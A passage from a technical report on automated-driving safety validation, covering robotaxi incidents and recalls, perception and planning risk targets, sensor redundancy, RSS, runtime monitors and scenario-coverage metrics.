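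Analysts can also combine conditions deliberately. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) gives the example of heavy rain, a bend with a radius of at most 100 metres, a speed of at least 100 km/h and a vehicle braking further ahead. Somebody has to screen the results, because some combinations don't test what they appear to test. This one needs a sideways acceleration of at least 7.7 metres per second squared, more than most tyres could manage on a soaked road, so almost any driver would leave the road before having to react to the braking vehicle.

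Measuring how much these methods miss is hard because it would require a complete list of failures. Waymo's scenario catalogue provides a partial check. It had no match for about a quarter of the simulated collisions from test drives, although a missing scenario does not necessarily mean that a hazard was missed. Incidents on public roads provide another check.

### Uber, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to a summary by the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, so it could not predict her path. Its software was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it did not identify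 the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Any driver could have foreseen this scenario. The system lacked an ordinary assumption about how people behave, so the crash does little to support the idea that failures come from situations nobody could imagine. It is also weak evidence of what a careful analysis would miss. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and that the safety driver was watching a video. Uber told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, but that was the company's own estimate for a single crash.

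### Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from reports by outside investigators whom Cruise hired:

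| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The car predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the other car meet, but the software does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane; braking now would avoid her completely |
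| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The investigators found no failed hardware or software, so the causes were functional insufficiencies. The full sequence was rare, but an analyst could have foreseen that a person might end up under the car. Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an event, and one description was "insane hypothetical". The investigators acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on. The car had no memory of a pedestrian who had just disappeared from view, and no rule requiring it to wait for someone to check.

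Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the updated car would have stayed where it was after the collision. The update did not address the car's acceleration towards the pedestrian or its late braking. Cruise installed the update in a supervised test fleet, and the company had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, as NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records. The update was therefore never tested in driverless service.

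### Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026

A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before it files the recall report. The company writes the report itself, so the descriptions below are largely Waymo's own.

**Towed vehicles.** In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Towing is common, but the software mispredicted how a vehicle at that angle would move. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo calls such an encounter "exceptionally rare". Even if so, several cars from a fleet can meet the same rare object, and they all have the same weakness, so the Poisson model's assumption of independent failures does not hold in such cases. Waymo updated the fleet by mid-January 2024, and none of its later recalls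 described here concerns towed vehicles.

NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates and chains that occurred between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more. Nobody was injured. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo had already identified these barriers as a weakness and was working on updates when NHTSA began asking. Waymo had therefore listed the failure, but its cars kept hitting the barriers while engineers worked on the problem. Waymo says the new software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, but not that it eliminated them.

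American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading children. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly concluded that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The rule against holding up buses was older, and caused this behaviour only after the prediction method changed. An analyst could easily have listed "passes a stopped school bus" as a failure condition, but the cause here was an interaction between two parts of the software.

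By the time Waymo updated its fleet in November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had begun to complain that fixes were not working. In a letter described by The Robot Report, the district counted 19 illegal passings of school buses, five of them after Waymo had said that updates would solve the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The software fix may have worked as intended here, since the car passed the bus because of the assistant's wrong answer. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving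 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that keeps cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding. Narrowing the ODD can reduce the risk before engineers have solved the problem, as long as the company can predict where floods will occur.

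Road works are about as foreseeable as a driving hazard can be, yet Waymo's problem with freeway closures has come back twice. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California banned the cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country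 and began work on another remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

**Emergency scenes.** San Francisco's complaints about blocked fire crews date from 2023 or earlier. In July 2026, NHTSA identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, describes a later case in which a Waymo car tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, where police cars weave across the freeway to slow the traffic behind them. Hogan had also found the practice confusing at first, but had slowed down and stayed behind the police.

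AutoSpies describes another failure, in May 2026, when a Waymo car stopped at the signal of an officer directing traffic. After passing vehicles blocked its view of the officer, the car moved off and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, too recently to judge whether it works. The Cruise car had made a similar mistake, acting as if a person it could no longer track had gone away. Other makers could add that failure to their lists without first having a crash.

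### What the incidents suggest

Someone could have listed each of these broad scenarios in advance, because pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, tow trucks pulling vehicles, and workers closing lanes are all ordinary events. This counts against the strongest version of Koopman's argument, that the main danger comes from situations too strange to anticipate.

However, the incidents support his warning that a fix may not work. The heavy-tail calculation assumes every fix works completely. If only half work, ten million miles of testing and fixing extend the distance between surprises to about 1.5 million miles instead of 2.7 million, even with only 10 kinds of surprise. An update can also add new failures, as Waymo's change to its prediction method did.

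The recall record is also a biased sample. Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA usually looks for a pattern of incidents before it treats a behaviour as a defect, so a one-off failure will seldom lead to a recall. Recalls would therefore look repetitive and foreseeable even if most failures were one-offs. Hindsight also makes failures look more foreseeable, since "school bus" is an easy category to name after cars have started passing school buses.

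A careful team can probably list most of the broad scenarios that matter, and has little excuse for leaving out school buses or road works. It cannot list all the variations and software interactions that will cause failures within those scenarios. A system that passes the test for a listed scenario may therefore still be dangerous in that scenario.

### Preparing for failures that are not on the list

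A car that can detect when it can't handle a situation can get help even if nobody predicted that situation. Streetsblog's opinion piece asks regulators to make companies show what a car does when its confidence drops, as well as how it handles a list of exceptional situations. Companies already rely on remote assistants for this. Koopman argues that the arrangement is safe only if the car requests help when it needs it, and the assistant understands the scene, has enough time and control to help, and gives the right answer.

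If surprises occur once per million miles, the car requests help in 80% of them, and the assistant resolves 90% of those requests, then 72% of surprises are resolved and an unresolved one occurs once per 3.6 million miles. If the car requests help in 95% of surprises, the distance rises to 6.9 million miles. These figures are the same whether there are 10 kinds of surprise or 100,000, so this defence is attractive to anyone who expects a heavy tail.

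The percentages are hard to achieve, though, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they have not trained for. A remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, which is too long when a child steps out from behind a van and the car has one second to react. No default manoeuvre is safe everywhere. A car that stops when it cannot interpret a scene may block a fire engine, and Cruise's car was carrying out a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk when it dragged the pedestrian.

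## Splitting a target between perception and planning

A target such as one collision in 25,000 encounters applies to the whole car, but different teams build the detector, the planner and the brakes, and each wants its own target. ISO 21448 suggests that makers of Level 3 and higher systems break the vehicle-level criterion down into component performance, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* finds the standard vague about how. If the method worked, engineers could test each component with far less data and multiply the results to get the car's failure rate. Deriving component targets is laborious but possible, whereas multiplying the results is much riskier because the components may fail at the same time for the same reason.

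### From a crash to a missed frame

Salay and colleagues derive a perception requirement for a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stopped car. A neural network checks laser scans for objects ten times a second.

1. The car should start braking gently about 35 metres away and stop 4 metres short. The dangerous behaviour is an interruption in braking.
2. In the worst case, the interruption begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car, when the moving car has slowed to about 7.9 metres per second. If it then accelerates as hard as it can for 0.48 seconds, emergency braking can no longer prevent a crash.
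3. At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is five frames. The tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, drops an object only after nine consecutive misses. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames.
4. Only misses of the car directly ahead count. Missing a cyclist on the pavement makes no difference here.

The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error raises these rates to 6.7% and 11%. An approach lasts at most 55 frames, so if each frame is an independent trial with miss rate *p*, the chance of at least 14 misses is

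P = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55

This gives about one in 87,000 for ordinary approaches and one in 490 for crowded ones, or one in 10,000 overall.

Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car every 500 metres and arrive at a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, the limit is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in 125 hours, which is far above a vehicle-level budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour. It is a cautious upper limit from a demonstration, so the real rate could be much lower. Nearly nine-tenths of it comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars there, because the estimate for those scenes rests on only 67 frames. Collecting more of these frames would be the easiest way to lower the limit.

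The requirement also depends on the rest of the car. The brakes in this case study can decelerate the car at only 2.86 metres per second squared. If they reached 7, a crash would require an interruption of about 0.9 seconds, or 18 missed frames. Under the same assumptions, the crash probability would fall about 160-fold with no improvement in the detector. A perception target is therefore valid only for a particular planner, tracker and set of brakes, and engineers have to derive it again when any of these change.

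### A pedestrian-braking system with published numbers

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its ODD is deliberately easy, limited to country roads in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object less than 4 seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for, say, a traffic cone.

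The team tested the system on images that it had not used in training:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

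The last limit appears twice because the written requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the results use 3%. The complete system meets only the 3% limit.

The team adapted these limits from earlier work rather than deriving them from a tolerable crash rate. They took the 93% from an example in AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on safety cases for machine learning, and then checked that it worked in their simulator. The 7% limit does not show how many pedestrians SMIRK would hit. The averages also hide poor performance on the hardest images. With the safety cage, SMIRK met every overall limit the team applied but missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians.

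In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK recognised the person in the first possible frame every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two drives. In one of these, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while the car was travelling at 16 metres per second. Perception worked correctly, but the car had too little room to stop.

### Why frames are the wrong unit

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 10⁻¹⁰. Now suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 wears something the detector never recognises. The detector misses that person in all ten frames, so ten consecutive misses happen about once in 1,000 encounters, ten million times as often. The miss rate per frame rises only from 10% to 10.09%, which would hardly show up in a test that counts frames.

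Misses clustered strongly in SMIRK's results. The detector alone missed about 0.13% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more. In fact, 0.13% did, about 75 times as many, even in a simulator with very little variety.

Salay and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their calculation. If a detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 were like this, the crash probability per approach would be about ten times the limit they calculated.

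A better requirement is defined over encounters. For example, the system must detect the pedestrian at least one second before impact in all but one of 50,000 encounters. Tests must then count encounters too, because a thousand frames of the same pedestrian provide little more evidence than a single frame. A dataset with millions of images may therefore contain only a few thousand independent tests.

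### Redundant channels

Engineers can also divide a target between channels that do the same job. According to Ciuffo and colleagues, an annex to ISO 21448 (C.6.3) describes how to do this when a dangerous failure happens only if several insufficiencies occur at once. If the architecture makes those insufficiencies sufficiently independent, makers can validate each one separately against a looser target.

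BMW's framework gives an example with a camera, a radar and a laser sensor. The car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The framework converts these counts into miss probabilities of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000, which allows for the small sample. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two of them miss is

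p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, applies the same idea to a much stricter target. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, which would take at least a billion hours of driving to demonstrate directly. According to the paper, about 10⁵ hours of recorded data are enough with redundant sensing. A simple version of the calculation gives a similar figure. Two independent subsystems that each fail in one hour out of 32,000 will both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the zero-failure rule, each needs about 95,000 hours of testing. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level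 Approach* (2020) similarly multiplies two failure rates of one per 10⁴ hours to get one per 10⁸.

All of the saving depends on independence. If two channels each miss a share *p* of encounters, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

For channels that each miss one encounter in 1,000, the result is:

| Correlation | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | Once in 1,000,000 encounters |
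| 0.001 | Once in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | Once in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | Once in 9,900 |

A correlation of 0.1 makes joint failures a hundred times as common as they would be if the channels failed independently. Channels that share no components can still have this correlation. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in dense fog, where each channel misses 10% of pedestrians, and neither misses anyone in clear weather. Each channel then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Even if the channels fail independently within the fog, both miss the pedestrian in 1% of foggy encounters, or one in 10,000 encounters overall.

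Separate development does not guarantee independence either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs to the same specification, and ran each program on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, far more than independence would predict. Neural networks trained on similar data may well share more weaknesses than those programs did. A camera and a radar should share fewer, because they work on different physical principles, but a child half hidden by a van is hard for both to detect.

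Makers could measure the correlation, but that would take nearly all the testing they hoped to avoid. If no two sensors in BMW's example missed the same pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, that would show only that joint misses happen in fewer than 3 in 1,000. Showing directly that they happen less than once in a million would take three million encounters. BMW's framework assumes independence in a first analysis and includes a separate step for dependent performance. That is the right order, but the claimed hundredfold reduction in testing applies only to the first analysis.

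Redundancy is still worth having. *The Safety Shell* (2023) tests multi-channel designs, including cases where an insufficiency affects two channels at once, and finds that a third channel clearly helps the car keep driving. But if any one channel can trigger the brakes, each new channel adds false alarms. Requiring all channels to agree has the opposite effect, which is why SMIRK's safety cage reduced false detections and increased misses.

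### Proving the planner safe

Mobileye's approach to planning relies on proof instead of statistics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that engineers can test perception on recorded data, but not planning, because other drivers react to what the car does. They therefore propose that planners obey Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), whose best-known rule sets the minimum distance to a car in front:

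d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ now stands for the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during that time and must then brake at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *B*. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 6 and 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is then 39 metres. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the minimum distance rises to 50 metres.

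Whenever the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake, after its response time, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over time that a car obeying this rule never runs into the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than *B*. Other rules cover cutting in, right of way, pedestrians and blocked views. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction or towards each other.

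The proof shows that the car will not cause a crash if the assumptions hold. Other drivers can still hit it, for example when it is boxed in on a motorway. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes this as an assume-guarantee structure. Somebody still has to choose the assumptions. A very high value for *B* covers almost every driver but requires gaps too large for normal traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the values. The rules for blocked views let the car assume that a hidden child will not run out faster than some limit. How slowly the car must pass a parked van depends on that limit, which cannot be derived mathematically.

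The guarantee also depends on correct perception. If the front car is travelling at 20 metres per second but perception reports 30, the planner keeps a gap of 39 metres when it needs 70. If perception misses the car, the planner keeps no gap. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has co-authors from Mobileye, states that RSS can ensure safe operation only if perception is free of errors. Using data from German highways, the paper calculates that the perception error rate must stay below 10⁻⁵ to achieve one collision per million hours. RSS therefore leaves nearly the whole risk budget to perception, for which there is no comparable proof.

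### When there is no interface

A pure end-to-end system has no separate components, so one response is to set targets for auxiliary outputs, such as a list of objects that the network produces alongside its driving plan. But a correct list does not show that the plan accounts for the objects on it. The network could list a child and still choose a path that hits her. To make a target for the list meaningful, engineers would have to measure how often errors in the list coincide with dangerous plans, and how often dangerous plans occur without them.

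Another response is to add a separate checker that can overrule the network. RSS could serve as one, but *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) points out that such checkers also rely on a perception system. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) therefore proposes a second perception path without AI, alongside a main path in which several AI models vote. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) requires the planner to always keep a fallback manoeuvre available and triggers it when the perception error exceeds a set limit, so a tighter limit triggers the fallback more often.

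*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes scoring a checker on how much danger it removes, how much danger remains, and how much useful driving it prevents. These scores do not require access to the network's internals, so they suit end-to-end systems. They also account for the possibility that a checker makes the car less safe. SMIRK's safety cage might do so, depending on how engineers weigh missed pedestrians against needless braking.

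A checker does not automatically reduce the testing, however. Suppose the network makes a dangerous plan in one encounter out of 1,000, and the target is one collision in 25,000 encounters. The checker must then catch 96% of the dangerous plans. By the zero-failure rule, to show this with 95% confidence, the checker must catch all of 75 dangerous plans. At one per 1,000 encounters, collecting those plans takes 75,000 encounters, the same number as testing the whole car. As with staged encounters, engineers save effort only if they can provoke realistic dangerous plans artificially.

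The remaining option is to test only the whole car. A limit of one collision in 25,000 encounters means the same for an end-to-end network as for a modular system, and the test does not assume that the parts are independent. BMW's framework calls relying on field tests alone the "approval trap" because of the amount of driving required. Simulation could reduce that amount, but a simulator for an end-to-end network has to produce realistic camera images and laser scans as well as realistic traffic, rather than just pass an object list to a planner.

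## Measuring scenario coverage

Engineers have to choose which situations to test, whether they are testing one component or the whole car. EU rules require manufacturers to generate scenarios that cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations. In their guidance on those rules, Ciuffo and colleagues ask for "sufficient coverage" but set no percentage. Even a percentage would be ambiguous, because coverage can mean several things.

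### Four meanings of 95%

| What the tests cover | Formula | What 95% could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes of the ODD | Attributes that appear in at least *n* tests ÷ all attributes | 19 of 20 kinds of road, weather and light |
| Scenario classes | Classes tested ÷ classes in the catalogue | 95 of 100 classes |
| Parameter ranges within a class | Cells tested ÷ cells in a grid of speeds, distances and so on | 475 of 500 cells |
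| Real-world exposure | Encounters per hour in tested classes ÷ all encounters per hour | The tested classes make up 95% of encounters |

The same tests can score very differently on these measures. Suppose a catalogue has 100 classes, and the 50 most common make up 99% of encounters. Testing only those 50 covers 50% of classes and 99% of exposure. If the car fails once in a million encounters in the common classes and once in 1,000 in the others, the untested 1% of encounters causes about ten times as many failures as the rest.

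Makers define their own operational design domain (ODD), so they can raise their scenario coverage by narrowing the ODD. DGITM's *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* (2024) calls this "streetlight syndrome". If a maker excludes every hazard its system cannot handle, the system counts as safe by definition. DGITM would let makers limit the ODD by road layout or top speed, but not by assuming that other drivers obey the speed limit.

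The number of cells in a grid of parameter values grows quickly as parameters are added. For a child stepping out from behind a van, ten ranges of car speed, ten of distance and five of walking speed make 500 cells. Three more parameters with ten ranges each make 500,000. A dangerous combination can also occupy a small part of one cell. Engineers therefore search for failures within a scenario as well as filling in the grid.

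To measure coverage of exposure, engineers need to know how often each situation occurs. Reichenbächer and colleagues propose estimating this from production-car data. In *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Myers and Saigol (2020) draw tests within each class at random, in proportion to how often each combination of speeds and distances occurs on the road. Engineers can run more tests in demanding classes than in easy ones and correct for this afterwards using each class's frequency.

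### Scenarios from layers of descriptors

All four measures need a list of attributes or classes. The EU guidance suggests building one from layers of descriptors, an approach it takes largely from France. DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems (ARTS)* (2022) uses five layers:

1. The fixed surroundings, such as the type of road and its signs.
2. The manoeuvre the car intends to make.
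3. The hazard, such as another road user's movement.
4. The car's response.
5. Anything that makes the response harder, such as poor visibility or grip.

DGITM generates scenarios by combining every layer except the response, which depends on the system. Its lists include three kinds of structure (ordinary road, tunnel and bridge), three kinds of carriageway, 23 manoeuvres and five kinds of third party, which make

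3 × 3 × 23 × 5 = 1,035 combinations

Scenarios can also include any combination of four complications (a moving obstruction to the view, bad weather, poor grip and an unexpected reaction from the other party), which multiplies this count by 16, to 16,560. Five speeds for the car and five for the other party bring the total to 414,000. Some combinations, such as angled parking in a tunnel, are practically impossible. DGITM still wants every generated scenario to enter the risk analysis, where analysts can label it "implausible" and so leave a record of what they dismissed.

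Ciuffo and colleagues offer no method for turning generated scenarios into a concrete catalogue. DGITM has tried using experts to write one. It counted about 60 broad scenarios in the EU regulation, extended them with more road users and blocked views, and separately drew up a list of 120. At a seminar in September 2024, participants still came up with scenarios that were not on any existing list. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) therefore accepts that generating scenarios cannot verify that makers have covered everything foreseeable. It suggests that regulators use a list mainly to catch omissions. If a maker has ignored a listed scenario within its ODD, the regulator has good reason to doubt the rest of the analysis, but handling every listed scenario does not prove the system safe.

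DGITM also suggests testing the most severe scenarios in each family and inferring that the car can handle the milder ones. This inference is sound for braking distances but much weaker for a trained perception model. A car that stops for a child at 50 km/h has room to stop at 30 km/h, but its detector may miss her in the slower case because of the background.

### Testing combinations economically

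Combinatorial testing, which comes from software engineering, reduces the number of tests. Engineers choose a number *t* and make sure that every combination of values for any *t* conditions appears in at least one test:

t-way coverage = *t*-way combinations that appear in the tests ÷ all possible *t*-way combinations

With *t* = 2, four tests are enough for three conditions that have two values each:

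| Test | Light | Road | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Adult |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Child |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Child |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Adult |

The table includes every pair of values, such as "night" and "child", but not every triple, such as a child on a wet road at night. Covering every triple would take all eight combinations.

The saving is much larger with more conditions. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent give more than a billion full combinations, but eight well-chosen tests cover every pair. There are 438,480 four-way combinations, and about 200 random tests would miss one on average. Wotawa (2022) uses combinatorial testing with ontologies (structured descriptions of the things in traffic and how they relate) to find critical scenarios for automated driving.

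Four-way testing is poorly suited to finding failures like the Waymo car's collision with a utility pole in Phoenix, even though that crash happened only because four conditions coincided. One of the four was a low damage score inside the perception system, which a description of traffic would not include. In 200 random tests, each four-way combination also appears only about a dozen times, too few to find a failure that happens once in 1,000 encounters.

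ISO 34505, published in 2025, sets out how to evaluate candidate scenarios and turn the selected ones into test cases, each with an objective, inputs, steps and an expected result. A simulation without an expected result adds to the coverage figure without testing anything. Engineers may have to select tests again when the software changes. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, describe a lane change in which one version of the software cuts in too close to another car. A more cautious version stays in its lane, so the same recorded traffic no longer tests a lane change.

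### Coverage on German motorways

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, applied coverage measures to real driving. They used highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways that contains more than 40,000 km of driving. Treating each vehicle in turn as the test vehicle, they extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a cut-in. They gave the scenarios 18 tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside on the left", and calculated

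tag coverage = Σ min(*n*, scenarios in the category with the tag) ÷ (*n* × tags × categories)

The sum runs over all 180 pairs of tag and category, and *n* is the number of examples that engineers want of each pair. Coverage was 100% with *n* = 10, and the published counts give about 97% with *n* = 100. Nine pairs have fewer than 100 examples, and eight of those involve the test vehicle changing lanes, where a collision is quite plausible. For instance, the data contain only 17 cases of a vehicle merging into an occupied lane with another vehicle alongside on the left.

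De Gelder and colleagues also found that about 75% of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario. In the remaining time, either no other vehicle was present or none matched any of the ten categories. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would have raised the figure to 100%. They point out that a category as broad as "driving on a motorway" could have the same effect while leaving out important information.

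Their measure of road users is harder to inflate in this way. It is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. Including vehicles behind the test vehicle or two lanes away lowered the share substantially, so engineers can tell what kind of scenario to add.

A city would need a far more complex scheme than the ten categories and 18 tags for cars and trucks on motorways. In 2025, Op den Camp and de Gelder described European projects that link separate scenario databases so that users can search them together. One of these projects, SYNERGIES, was still developing measures of how well a selected set of scenarios covers an ODD.

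### Deciding when to stop collecting

Measures of this kind compare data with a catalogue, but the catalogue may lack whole types of scenario. Hauer and colleagues treat the problem as one of collecting football stickers. A collector who knows how common each sticker is can work out how many to buy for a good chance of a full album. For scenarios, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sort *R* recorded encounters into types and estimate the probability of each type from its share of the total.
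2. Add an imaginary undiscovered type with probability p_new, and scale down the others to make room for it.
3. Simulate random encounters until every type has come up. Repeat this many times to find the number *S* by which 95% of the simulated collections are complete.
4. If *R* is larger than *S*, treat the catalogue as complete for types at least as common as p_new.

The chance of a complete collection after *S* encounters is approximately the product of 1 − e^(−pS) over all types, where *p* is the probability of each type. If the imaginary type is much rarer than the others, this reduces to the zero-failure rule, and *S* is about 3 ÷ p_new. For an invented motorway catalogue of 15 types, Hauer and colleagues found:

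| Probability of the undiscovered type | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,991 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,966 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 332,544 |

The last figure is about 10% higher than the zero-failure rule gives. An invented city catalogue of 30 types needed 46,007 encounters even for an undiscovered type with a 1 in 1,000 probability, because the simulated collections also had to include some very rare known types. Only one of the four catalogues in the experiments came from real driving. People had defined its six types by hand and assigned the data to them, so the data could not have revealed a seventh.

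This test considers one undiscovered type at a time, but a car may meet many, and their probabilities add up. Engineers can get a stronger result by fixing the catalogue first and then recording new encounters. If 300,000 independent new encounters all fit the catalogue, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that the missing types together make up fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters.

### The chance that the next encounter is new

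In practice, new types usually keep turning up. Good–Turing estimation, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the types seen exactly once to estimate how often this will happen:

chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ encounters

Suppose engineers have sorted 200,000 encounters by type, and 40 types came up exactly once. The estimated probability that the next encounter is of a new type is 40 ÷ 200,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000. This works because 40 of the 200,000 encounters have a type that appears nowhere else in the collection, so each would have been new if it had come last. If another 20 types came up exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 1.1 to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴.

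The sticker method would require much more data here. It assigns each of the 40 rare types a probability of 1 in 200,000, so a maker would need about 1.3 million encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing all of them. In general, a catalogue cannot pass that test while it contains a type seen only once. Good–Turing estimation is more useful to a maker that must decide what to do with an incomplete catalogue.

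Both methods assume that encounters are independent and that future driving resembles the recorded driving. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup, so a fleet's records would count it as a type seen twice rather than once, and the estimated chance of encountering a new type would be too low. Engineers should therefore merge such repeats before counting.

A new type of scenario is not necessarily a dangerous one. If *u* is the chance that an encounter is of a new type, then

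failures per encounter = (1 − *u*) × failure rate in known types + *u* × failure rate in new types

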